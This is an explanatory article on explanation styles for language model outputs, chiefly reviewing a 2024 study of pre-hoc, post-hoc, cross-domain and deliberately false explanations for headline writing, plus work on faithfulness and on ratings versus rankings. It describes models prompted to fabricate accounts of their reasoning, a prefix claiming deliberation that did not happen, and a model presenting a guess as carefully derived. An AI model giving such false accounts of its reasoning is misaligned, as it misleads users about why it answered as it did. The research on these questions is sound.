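# Explanation styles for language model outputs: before the answer, after it, through a related domain, or deliberately false

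## What ways can a language model justify an answer?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who ask it questions often want reasons as well as an answer. The model can give those reasons before the answer, after it, or through a related subject, or it can make them up if the prompt asks it to. Here, *explanation* and *justification* both mean any text a model gives as the reason for its answer, whether or not that text describes how the model reached it.

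Work on such explanations predates chat assistants. *e-SNLI* (2018) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some of its models picked a label and then explained it, while others explained first and picked the label from the explanation. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested both orders in prompting, where a few worked examples in the input replace training. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, added explanations that reason about another domain, deliberately false explanations and a bare claim of careful thought, and compared all the styles on one headline-writing task. Readers ranked responses with an explanation above those with the bare claim when they saw them side by side, but gave all the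 styles similar ratings when they saw them one at a time.

### Generation one token at a time

The order of answer and explanation matters because of how these models write. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the mainstream design is *autoregressive*: it generates the tokens from left to right. The design rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

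$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out that this identity holds for any distribution over sequences. The model learns the individual factors in training, so it can draw a new token given the ones before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which the model picks a token, appends it to the context, and predicts the next token from the longer context.

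According to *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), a component of the network called a causal mask restricts each position to the text that precedes it. A model's own earlier sentences therefore enter its later predictions in the same way as the user's question, whether or not those sentences are any good.

### The styles and their prompts

Sharma and colleagues took their task from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing. The model reads the first sentence or two of a news article and writes a headline. They ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in April 2024, so the models are now dated. In one example, from an article about divorce, the writer says she didn't expect to become an "ex wife", admits to drunk texting and a little stalking, and promises readers in the same position that they will survive.

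Every prompt tells the model that it is a talented journalist and then gives it the snippet. Some prompts also include *history*, earlier articles by the same author with their headlines. These are the five articles most similar to the snippet, unless the style requires different ones.

| Style | Request without history | Request with history |
|---|---|---|
| None | A headline, with no demand for reasons | The same, with the five articles as context |
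| Prefix | A headline; the researchers then paste a sentence in front of it | Not used |
| Pre-hoc | An explanation of how the model chose the headline, then the headline | The same, with the explanation referring to the earlier headlines |
| Post-hoc | The headline, then an explanation of how the model chose it | The same, with the explanation referring to the earlier headlines |
| Cross-domain | Five guesses at headlines the author might write in another field, such as art or politics, then the real headline in the light of those guesses | The same, drawing on the earlier headlines too |
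| False | The headline, then a "completely fake explanation" that departs from the logic the model followed | A fake explanation that refers to randomly chosen, unrelated articles |

No prompt produces the prefix, a sentence that begins "After thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities" and introduces the headline from the plain prompt. The prefix style therefore appears only in the survey of human readers, not in the automatic scoring.

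The paper's main table lists eleven styles for the survey, counting the versions with and without history separately, but according to the appendix, the survey showed the original journalist's headline instead of the plain answer with history. Sharma and colleagues used six more styles only for automatic scoring, including chain-of-thought prompts, which tell the model to think step by step before it answers. The team kept those out of the survey partly because the simplest version reads much like a pre-hoc explanation.

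The styles in this list differ in four ways: whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, what it is about, whether it is meant to be true, and whether it has any content. Sorting them this way shows which styles differ in only one respect and so can be compared cleanly.

| Style | Position | Subject matter | Aim | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Before | The model's own effort | A claim supplied by the researchers | No reasoning |
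| Pre-hoc | Before | The headline | An ordinary account | Reasons |
| Post-hoc | After | The headline | An ordinary account | Reasons |
| Cross-domain | Before | Other fields | Useful guesses | Invented headlines |
| False | After (without history) | The headline | Deliberate untruth | Made-up reasons |

Pre-hoc and post-hoc explanations differ only in position. Without history, false and post-hoc explanations differ only in truthfulness, since both prompts require the headline first. False and pre-hoc explanations differ in both position and truthfulness, so a gap between them has two possible causes. History makes comparisons with the false style harder to interpret, because that style then also replaces similar articles with random ones, and its prompt, as printed, no longer specifies which part should come first.

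The cross-domain style differs from the others because the model is prompted for five guesses instead of an explanation, and readers see those guesses where the other styles give reasons. If readers dislike the result, the cause could be the change of subject or simply the five irrelevant headlines. In the version without history, the prompt also refers to the person who wrote "these headlines" but includes no headlines.

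Sharma and colleagues did not include a false explanation before the headline, related-domain reasoning after it, or empty text as long as a real explanation. The prefix is a single sentence, so it differs from the full explanations in both length and substance.

### What the order does to the probabilities

Write $x$ for everything in the prompt, instructions included, $y$ for the answer and $e$ for the explanation. A pre-hoc response draws the explanation from the prompt, and then the answer from both:

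$$e\sim p(e\mid x),\qquad y\sim p(y\mid x,e)$$

A post-hoc response reverses the draws:

$$y\sim p(y\mid x),\qquad e\sim p(e\mid x,y)$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the same pair of formulas under the names explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. The chain rule allows a single joint distribution $p(e,y\mid x)$ to be split either way. If a model sampled exactly from one fixed joint distribution, both orders would give any particular answer with the same probability. In practice, the two prompts contain different instructions, so $x$ differs, and left-to-right training does not force the model's conditional probabilities to agree across the two orders.

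Explaining before answering can change how likely a model is to give a particular answer. Suppose a model says "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time when it replies at once. When told to explain first, it uses one argument in 70% of its responses and then answers "yes" with probability 0.9. In the other 30%, it uses a different argument and answers "yes" with probability 0.2. Its answer now depends on which argument it writes, and its overall chance of "yes" is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$. Whether explaining first makes real models more accurate varies by task and has to be tested.

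A post-hoc explanation cannot change the answer, because the model has already written the answer when it starts the explanation and cannot go back to edit it. The explanation may contradict or even retract the answer, but it played no part in producing it. Ye and Durrett make this point for greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, and it also holds for ordinary random sampling. It does not hold for search procedures that generate several complete responses and keep the best-scoring one, because the text after an answer can then affect which answer the user receives. It also assumes left-to-right generation, which diffusion language models do not use.

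An instruction to explain can change the answer even when the explanation comes last, because the instruction is in the prompt, ahead of the answer. Ye and Durrett saw this with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on a synthetic set of reading questions. Accuracy rose from 72.0% when the worked examples in the prompt had only answers to 81.1% when each example also had an explanation after its answer. The explanations in the examples can account for that gain, but the model's own explanations cannot, because they came after its answers. For OPT, another of the four models they tested, the same change made almost no difference (40.5% against 40.2%).

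In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction to explain, with no worked examples. They had three open-weight models play survey respondents and answer questions about affordable housing, once with only a choice and once with a choice followed by a brief explanation. Across 360 matched comparisons per model, the choice differed in 1.4% of cases for Gemma 3, 3.6% for Qwen 2.5 and 20.6% for Phi-4. Cai and colleagues sampled with some randomness and did not compare two runs of the choice-only format, so these figures overstate the instruction's effect by an unknown amount. Part of Phi-4's 20.6% may be variation that would appear between any two runs.

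When a study doesn't fix whether the explanation comes before or after the answer, the effects of the two are hard to separate. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models graduate economics problems and found that accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.56 when the prompt ended with "Provide a complete explanation." The models were free to write their working before the answer, so the sentence may have helped by prompting useful steps. Even without it, 58.3% of responses contained an explanation. The "none" style in the headline study may also produce unrequested explanations, because its prompt leaves the model free to respond as it likes. The kind of explanation requested also mattered in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026). Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models' choices between gambles closer to those of an idealised rational agent, while asking for full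 mathematical reasoning often helped less.

If a researcher asks for an explanation only after the model has answered, neither the request nor the explanation can affect the answer. Post-hoc prompts usually do not work this way. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a single structured record, with the answer in one field and one to three sentences of explanation in the next, so the request for an explanation is already in the prompt when the model answers. The headline prompts work the same way.

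A pre-hoc explanation can influence the answer, but its position doesn't guarantee that it will. The explain-first models of *e-SNLI* predicted the label from the explanation alone, $p(y\mid e)$, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that the explanation must then contain enough information to determine the label. A prompted model still has access to the question when it answers, so it can work from the question and ignore the explanation it has just written. For this reason, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves the name "explain-then-predict" for systems that answer from the explanation alone, and classifies chain-of-thought prompting separately. Ye and Durrett, and most later authors on prompting, apply the name to any response in which the explanation comes first.

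Before its final answer, a reasoning model generates a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that users may see in full, in summary or not at all. Sun writes this process as $r\sim p(r\mid x)$ followed by $y\sim p(y\mid x,r)$, where $r$ is the trace. This has the same form as a pre-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation from a reasoning model comes after both the trace and the visible answer, so the model draws it from $p(e\mid x,r,y)$. Telling the model to answer first applies only to the visible part of its output. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) treats the trace and the explanation in the final output as separate texts and checks one against the other. Its evaluation prompt describes a model that guesses in its trace and then presents the guess to the user as carefully derived.

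The word "post-hoc" has two meanings in this literature. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) uses it in the sense above, for an explanation that depends on a label the model has already chosen. Earlier work on explainability used it for methods applied to a trained model from outside. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) defines it by the extra operations that follow a prediction, with LIME as its example. LIME perturbs the input many times, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to the results to show which words mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) still uses the older meaning and contrasts these "post-hoc" methods with the explanations that language models write about themselves. A finding that post-hoc explanations are more reliable may therefore be about perturbation methods,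 and not about whether a model should explain before or after it answers.

### Four kinds of falsity

For the false style, Sharma and colleagues ask the model for an account of its process that departs from "the actual logic you followed". This assumes that the model can report that logic, which nobody checked. Sharma and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that a model's ordinary explanation matches its reasoning. An ordinary explanation of the ex-wife headline may credit the snippet's humour when something else drove the choice, and a fabricated one may happen to name a factor that mattered. The experiment controls whether the model is told to lie, but whether its explanation matches its process remains unknown in every condition.

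An explanation can also get facts wrong. In one of Ye and Durrett's examples, the passage states that a publisher issued the manga *Seito Shokun!* in 24 volumes, and a distracting paragraph gives the number 64 for another title. InstructGPT explained that *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters and answered 64. Ye and Durrett call such an explanation nonfactual, judging it only against the supplied passage. It might still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, since the model may have answered 64 because it had attached that number to the wrong title. A model can also cite correct facts that had no effect on its answer.

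A *placebo explanation* fails because it has the form of an explanation but no informative content, as when a model writes that it chose a headline because the headline seemed the most suitable one. That sentence doesn't mislead anyone about the article. The prefix is close to a placebo because it shows no reasoning and gives no information about the headline, but it also claims a long deliberation that the plain prompt never called for and that probably didn't happen.

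Lastly, an explanation can *argue for a wrong conclusion*. In one prompt from *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model receives a multiple-choice question, the option a model originally chose and the explanation for that choice, and has to rewrite the explanation in the same style to support a different option. Another prompt then has a model answer the question from the rewritten explanation. The rewrite can mislead through true statements, by selecting them or weighing them badly. If the original choice was wrong, the rewrite may argue for the right one, so experimenters studying false reasoning have to check the new option against the answer key.

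Another fault is a mismatch between the explanation and the answer. Ye and Durrett measure this as *consistency*, meaning whether the answer follows from the explanation as a person reads it. In their example, InstructGPT correctly gives two men's birth years as 1835 and 1808, then wrongly names the man born in 1835 as the older.

These distinctions limit what any one task can test. A headline has no single correct version, so an explanation can hardly argue for the wrong one. False explanations in the headline study can therefore only be false about the process or the author's past work. Questions with a checkable answer allow all four kinds.

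### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what actually determined the model's answer. The usual reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing and proposed graded criteria. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a faithfulness measure as a function $\mathcal{F}(x,y,\varepsilon,M)$ of the question, the answer, the explanation $\varepsilon$ and the model $M$. Because the measure depends on the model, the same explanation, word for word, can be faithful for one model and unfaithful for another. Researchers cannot observe the reasoning process directly, and Sun stresses that they depend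 on indirect tests, which may give different results.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of both whether the model was correct and whether the interpretation is faithful. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but judging faithfulness requires evidence about the model, so fluency does not show that an explanation is faithful.

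*Trust* is a reader's attitude toward the model or its answer. Sharma and colleagues quote Lee and See's definition, which ties trust to situations of uncertainty and vulnerability where a person expects an agent to help with their goals. Sharma and colleagues' survey measured trust through agreement with the sentence "I trust this assistant" and through rankings of trustworthiness. They acknowledge that the survey created no real uncertainty for participants, so it departs from that definition.

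*Reliance* is what the reader does with the answer, such as accepting or rejecting it. Someone can say they trust an assistant and still rewrite every headline it offers, or distrust it and accept the headline because a deadline is near. Sharma and colleagues describe their deliberately false explanations as a test of whether any explanation at all sustains "human reliance", but they collected ratings and rankings, which measure attitudes, and their participants did not choose whether to publish or discard a headline.

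When answers can be checked, a researcher can also compute *false trust*, the share of wrong answers among those a reader judges correct. If a reader judges 40 answers correct and 10 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. The measure leaves out the answers the reader rejected, so an explanation style can lower it by making readers more suspicious of all answers, including correct ones.

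## What did the direct comparison of the styles find?

Sharma and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory published their main study in June 2024. Their 99 participants rated all the styles about equally, but their rankings clearly separated most of them. The team also scored the models' answers automatically and concluded that asking for explanations barely lowers answer quality. Their tables contain exceptions to that, and some of their claims about the rankings go further than their tests support.

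### How the survey worked

The team drew 16 article snippets at random from the benchmark's 1,500 validation examples and replaced any on subjects, such as politics, that might affect trust for unrelated reasons. Participants imagined they were star news reporters who had to recruit assistants to help with headlines. They first played a short game of matching headlines to topics as an attention check. Each participant then received one randomly chosen snippet and saw eleven responses to it, one at a time and in random order.

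Ten of the eleven responses contained a headline from GPT-3.5, which Sharma and colleagues chose over the paywalled GPT-4 because more participants would have used it. The other contained the original journalist's headline, in case some participants distrusted anything written by AI. Participants were told that a response might come from a person or a model. The journalist's headline was the only check on a general bias against AI, but the paper's main table leaves it out and the results section doesn't discuss its ratings.

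Participants rated their agreement with three statements about each response on a five-point scale: "This response makes sense", "This response actively helps me decide on a final headline" and "I trust this assistant". They then ranked the responses within each of three groups by trustworthiness. Each participant repeated this with a second snippet, for a total of 66 ratings and six rankings. The survey took about half an hour instead of the planned 15 minutes, and participants received a $5 gift card.

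### Flat ratings, clear rankings

Most participants agreed with all three statements for every response, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5. Sharma and colleagues tested for differences between the responses with a mixed-effects regression, a model that can allow for some people giving higher ratings than others. The p-value was 0.86 for making sense, 0.92 for usefulness and 0.60 for trust. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the styles were equal, so these values are no evidence that style mattered. Participants' previous exposure to AI-generated content had a small but detectable effect on trust (p = 0.006). The only exposure groups that differed significantly, "occasional" and "very regular", were an eighth of a standard deviation apart.

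This result doesn't establish that the styles are equal. Each response type received about 198 ratings. If those ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a direct comparison of two styles would usually detect a gap of 0.3 points but would often miss a gap of 0.1. Sharma and colleagues ran pairwise tests on the ratings only where the overall test had found a difference, so they never directly compared the ratings of false and ordinary explanations. An overall test across eleven responses can miss a difference that involves only one or two of them.

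The rankings were very different. The team compared each pair of responses within a group using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of ranks tends to be higher than another. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for running many tests.

| Group | Responses ranked | Pairs that differed | Pairs that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | Prefix, pre-hoc, post-hoc, false | Five of six (largest p = 6.3 × 10⁻⁸) | Pre-hoc and post-hoc (p = 0.53) |
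| With history | Pre-hoc, post-hoc, false | All three (largest p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷) | None |
| Cross-domain | Pre-hoc and cross-domain, each with and without history | Four of six (largest p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸) | Pre-hoc and cross-domain with history (p = 0.083) and without (p = 0.062) |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs differed. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading replies when they can compare them with others, but are poor at catching deception in a single reply. They also suggest that the preference may be too subtle for people to notice in themselves. Since most users see one response at a time, they expect everyday reactions to resemble the ratings more than the rankings.

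### Why ratings and rankings can disagree

The rankings and ratings may disagree partly because they differ in resolution. People ranking responses have to put them in order, and the ranking doesn't show how large the gap is. Suppose a reader's trust in two responses is 4.2 and 3.9 on the five-point scale. She has to enter whole numbers, so she gives both a 4, but she still ranks the first one higher. If most readers have the same slight preference, the rankings will show a strong difference and the ratings hardly any.

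*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found frequent disagreement of this kind. People scored responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 1 to 7. Separately, people chose the better response in a pair or called the two equal. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, they disagreed in 59.4%. The responses in the inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality than those in the consistent pairs, as the resolution account predicts.

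Some of that 58% is ordinary noise. Even within the ranking task, a fourth annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one side chose a tie. But the choice of measure also affected comparisons between whole systems, where noise in single judgments should partly average out. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that generate several responses and keep the one that a scoring model scores highest. One scoring model was trained on rankings and the other on ratings. When people evaluated the responses by ranking, the rankings-trained system beat the original model by 11.2% and the ratings-trained system beat it by 5.3%. When people evaluated them by rating, the margins were 4% and 5%, respectively.

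The evaluability hypothesis is another explanation for such splits. It holds that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison, so they have little influence when a person sees each option alone (*separate evaluation*) and more when a person sees several together (*joint evaluation*). Hsee (1996) tested this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more, although that gap alone was not significant (p = 0.1). Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

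A study in the later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, resembles the headline ratings more closely. In it, 294 students rated a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar foreign exam. Each student saw one of four scores, and students received different amounts of background information.

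| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400) | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no reference point rated the four applicants similarly, with no significant difference between any two. Students who knew the range gave each score a different rating. Both groups cared about exam scores, but only the students who knew the range could tell whether a score was good.

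The headline ratings may have been flat for the same reason, though this is an interpretation that Sharma and colleagues didn't set out to test. Few people know how detailed or candid an assistant's explanation of a headline ought to be. A reader who sees only a false explanation has little to compare it with, but can see that the other explanations fit the article better when it appears beside three other responses.

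Two features of the survey suggest that evaluability isn't the whole explanation. First, each person rated eleven responses to the same snippet in a row. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who evaluate options one after another can remember the earlier ones and compare, so evaluations are purely separate only when each person sees a single option. Second, participants had already ranked all three groups before they rated responses to the second snippet. If they lacked only a reference point, their ratings should have spread apart in the second round. Sharma and colleagues could check this in their data, but they don't report the two rounds separately.

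When the survey switched from ratings to rankings, people both saw the responses together and gave a different type of answer. Hsee and colleagues treat these as separate influences, which they call evaluation mode and evaluation scale. In the dictionary study everyone named a price, so only the mode could explain the reversal. In the headline study, the mode, the scale, or both could be responsible. Having people rate responses side by side on the original five-point scale would separate the two influences.

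In another experiment in the review, students priced two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw only one player offered more on average for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212), but those who saw both offered more for the clearer-sounding one ($228 against $204). This reversal disappeared when the researchers told other students the usual range of distortion. Those who saw only one player then offered $222 for the clearer-sounding one and $177 for the other. To run a similar test on explanations, a researcher could show people good and bad examples before they rate anything. If the ratings then differed by style, evaluability would explain at least part of the flat result.

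The preferences in the headline study faded but did not reverse. Hsee distinguishes fading from a reversal, in which people prefer one option when they judge the two together and the other when they judge them separately. Both evaluability and the coarse scale can explain the fading.

Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* suggests a reason for flat ratings other than the lack of a reference point. Across four studies, they found that people average the parts of a bundle when they see it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. For example, listing a job at a small credit union beside one at Goldman Sachs can weaken a résumé that an employer reads alone, because it lowers the average quality, but it counts as extra experience when the employer compares résumés. A passable explanation attached to a good headline could similarly improve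 the response's rank without improving its rating, though the headline study didn't test this either.

The ratings may also have been insensitive for simpler reasons. Each participant answered the same three positively worded questions 22 times, in a survey twice as long as planned, and some may have started agreeing with everything. The survey also included no obviously bad response, such as a headline for a different article, to test whether participants would give low ratings at all.

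Sharma and colleagues consider rankings the more robust measure of preference. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that experiments on joint and separate evaluation don't establish whether either is reliable. A side-by-side comparison can draw attention to a difference that would never matter to someone reading a single response. People rated one response at a time, which is closer to ordinary use, but that doesn't make their ratings accurate reports of trust.

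### What the rankings can support

Sharma and colleagues conclude from the rankings that adding an explanation increases trust. But participants only rated the plain headline and never ranked it. The only ranked response without an explanation was the one with the prefix, and some participants listed the assistant saying it "thought long and deeply" as a feature that made responses less trustworthy. So the explanations may have ranked higher because they increased trust, because the prefix reduced it, or both. Some participants also cited a lack of explanation as a reason for trust, while others cited it as a reason for distrust, so a plain headline might have ranked well.

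The team also reports that post-hoc explanations outrank the other types both with and without history. The tests support this only with history, where participants ranked post-hoc above pre-hoc and false explanations. Without history, the difference between post-hoc and pre-hoc was not significant (p = 0.53). No group included both post-hoc and cross-domain explanations, so the survey did not compare those two directly.

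Cross-domain and pre-hoc explanations did not differ significantly, with or without history. All four significant differences in that group are between a response with history and one without. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that people trust explanations that refer to the author's earlier headlines. But the model also had those headlines when it wrote the new one, so the new headline itself may have been better.

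Each style has its own prompt, and the model can write a different headline for each, which complicates every comparison in the survey. When people rank a post-hoc response above a false one, they may be responding to the headline. Sharma and colleagues observe that the automatic scores for headline quality roughly follow the order of the trust rankings. A cleaner experiment would attach several explanations to the same headline.

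False explanations ranked below ordinary ones in both history conditions. With history, participants may have objected to the random articles rather than the falsity, since they also said that "irrelevant information" lowered their trust. Even without history, the result is evidence about plausibility and only weak evidence about faithfulness. The fake prompt relies on the model having access to its own reasoning, which nobody checked, and participants couldn't see that reasoning anyway. They could only react to what they read, which may have been a far-fetched story about how the headline came about.

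The statistical tests also overstate how certain the rankings are. A Mann-Whitney test assumes that the two sets of ranks are independent, but here the same people supplied both. Someone who puts one response first can't put another first as well. If a person ranks $k$ responses and every order is equally likely, any two ranks have a correlation of $-1/(k-1)$, and the variance of the difference between them is

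$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i-R_j)=2\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k-1}\right)=2\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rank. Independent ranks would give $2\sigma^2$. The test therefore works with a standard error that is too small, by a factor of about 1.15 in a group of four and 1.22 in a group of three. Each person also ranked every group twice, and the two rounds are unlikely to be independent of each other.

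These problems probably don't overturn the main results. The largest significant p-value in the group with history is $1.4\times10^{-7}$. It rises to roughly 0.002 after correcting for the forced ranks and assuming, at worst, that the second round added no new information. That is still below the Bonferroni threshold for all fifteen comparisons, which is about 0.003. A test designed for ranks from the same people, such as the Friedman test followed by paired comparisons, would be more suitable. The paper's text gives p-values for the rankings but no average ranks or effect sizes, so readers can judge whether the preferences were due to chance more easily than how strong they were.

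### What the automatic scores measure

To find out whether explanations make the answers themselves worse, Sharma and colleagues compared each generated headline with the journalist's original using ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words. It is usually calculated from the share of the generated words that appear in the original (precision, $P$) and the share of the original words that appear in the generated text (recall, $R$), combined as

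$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, rather than the number of shared words.

As an invented example, suppose the original headline is "How to Survive Being an Ex Wife" and the model writes "An Ex Wife Explains How to Survive". Each has seven words, and they share six, so ROUGE-1 is 6/7, or 0.86. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both headlines has three words, so ROUGE-L is 3/7, or 0.43. "There Is Life After Divorce" would also suit the article, but it shares no words with the original and scores zero on both measures.

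ROUGE is therefore a poor measure of headline quality, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many good headlines differ from the journalist's. They also tested the models on two other tasks in the LaMP benchmark: writing a title for a research paper from its abstract (LaMP-5) and writing a tweet in a particular user's style from a description of it (LaMP-7). They ran GPT-3.5 on all of the roughly 1,500 examples per task, but GPT-4 on only 300 to save money. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores, with the best of the four explanation styles in bold.

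| Task | Model | History | None | Pre-hoc | Post-hoc | Cross-domain | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | GPT-3.5 | No | 0.133 | 0.128 | **0.136** | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| Headlines | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.138 | 0.138 | **0.143** | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Headlines | GPT-4 | No | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.130 | **0.131** |
| Headlines | GPT-4 | Yes | 0.139 | 0.141 | **0.150** | 0.144 | 0.139 |
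| Paper titles | GPT-3.5 | No | 0.409 | 0.416 | **0.425** | 0.406 | 0.313 |
| Paper titles | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.419 | 0.420 | **0.443** | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Paper titles | GPT-4 | No | 0.389 | 0.358 | **0.395** | 0.371 | 0.387 |
| Paper titles | GPT-4 | Yes | 0.400 | 0.397 | **0.438** | 0.400 | 0.401 |
| Tweets | GPT-3.5 | No | 0.322 | **0.355** | 0.336 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Tweets | GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.367 | 0.358 | 0.375 | 0.325 | **0.383** |
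| Tweets | GPT-4 | No | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.270 | **0.285** | 0.260 |
| Tweets | GPT-4 | Yes | 0.283 | **0.279** | 0.273 | 0.177 | 0.277 |

The headline scores are low, and within each row they are close together. Sharma and colleagues report that post-hoc explanations seem to score best across all three tasks, but the differences are not statistically significant. In these figures, post-hoc explanations score higher than the other explanation styles in seven of the twelve rows, including every row for paper titles but none for tweets.

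The team found no significant trade-off between explanation style and performance except in one GPT-3.5 comparison, between pre-hoc explanations with history and cross-domain explanations without it. That finding comes from the headline task, and the team judged significance by whether the error bars overlapped. The two scores are 0.138 and 0.125. If they are independent, their difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2, so the evidence for even this exception is weak. A paired test would have been more precise because both scores come from the same snippets, but it might or might not have found a significant difference.

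The appendix shows much larger gaps outside the headline task. On paper titles without history, GPT-3.5 scored 0.425 with post-hoc explanations and 0.313 with false ones, a difference more than eight times its standard error. With history, the scores were 0.443 and 0.266. GPT-4's scores without history were nearly the same (0.395 and 0.387). With history, it scored 0.037 lower with false explanations, which is within noise.

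### What could have caused the drop on paper titles?

In the prompt without history, the title comes before the false explanation. If GPT-3.5 followed that order, writing the explanation can't have caused its drop. The cause must then be the prompt itself, or how the team obtained and scored the title.

One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 applied the word "fake" in the instruction to the title as well as to the explanation. A stronger model such as GPT-4 might be better at applying it only to the explanation.

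Errors in extracting the answers could also explain the false style's low score. Sharma and colleagues used regular expressions, which search text for a fixed pattern, to separate each title from its explanation before scoring it. In the printed headline prompts, the model must write the label "Generated Headline:" before its answer. If GPT-3.5 used a different label or put it elsewhere, the search could return nothing or the wrong passage. If the search returned nothing for 23% of the false-style titles, and the rest scored as well as plain ones, the average would fall from 0.409 to about 0.313, the score the team reported.

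The false prompt with history gives more reason to suspect that extraction affected the score. As printed, the prompt leaves out the label and asks only for a fake explanation of how the model chose the headline. GPT-3.5 got its lowest title score among the explanation styles, 0.266, with this prompt. The unrelated papers in the prompt probably didn't cause the low score, because GPT-3.5 scored 0.407 when it received random papers and a plain request for a title.

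Neither candidate accounts for the whole pattern. The false prompts barely affected GPT-3.5's scores on headlines, and on tweets with history the false style was the best of the four. The problem was mostly limited to GPT-3.5 on paper titles, where it also did badly when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. With as many of the author's earlier papers as would fit in the prompt, up to 25, GPT-3.5's title score fell to 0.235, while GPT-4 scored 0.381 on the same task. GPT-3.5's title scores could evidently drop sharply for reasons unrelated to false explanations.

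A researcher could probably settle this from the responses by counting how often the search found a title, scoring the remaining titles separately, and reading a sample to see whether GPT-3.5 had made the titles fake too. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many extractions failed, and they don't discuss this drop when they conclude that performance doesn't suffer.

GPT-4's cross-domain score on tweets is another exception. With history it was 0.177, compared with 0.283 for the plain request with history and 0.285 for the cross-domain style without history. GPT-3.5 dropped too, but only from 0.367 with the plain request to 0.325. The five guesses come before the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, so they could have drawn GPT-4 away from the requested tweet. The model also writes several candidate texts in this style, so there are more chances to extract the wrong one. We can't tell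 from the published scores which of these explains the drop.

### From higher trust to advice about prompts

Sharma and colleagues recommend prompting models for explanations, because people trusted explained responses more in the rankings and performance did not suffer. The claim about performance holds fairly well for the ordinary pre-hoc and post-hoc styles. Most of their scores are close to those for the plain request, although GPT-4's pre-hoc score for titles without history was lower (0.358 against 0.389), a difference that could be chance. The claim about trust is weaker, since no one ranked a plain headline and the advantage disappeared in the ratings.

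The survey also gave participants little reason to be careful about what they trusted. They were role-playing with an article they hadn't written and a headline no one would publish, and their pay didn't depend on choosing well. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the task wasn't personal to participants and that the survey relied on self-reports without an objective measure of trust. They planned further studies to address both limitations.

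More trust is not always better. Sharma and colleagues cite Lee and See's view that trust should match what a system can do, since too much leads people to over-rely on it and too little leads them to neglect it. A headline has no correct answer, so the survey can't show whether participants' trust was justified. Later studies used problems with checkable answers, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also controlled how often the AI was right, to measure how often people believed it when it was wrong.

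## Does explaining first change the answer?

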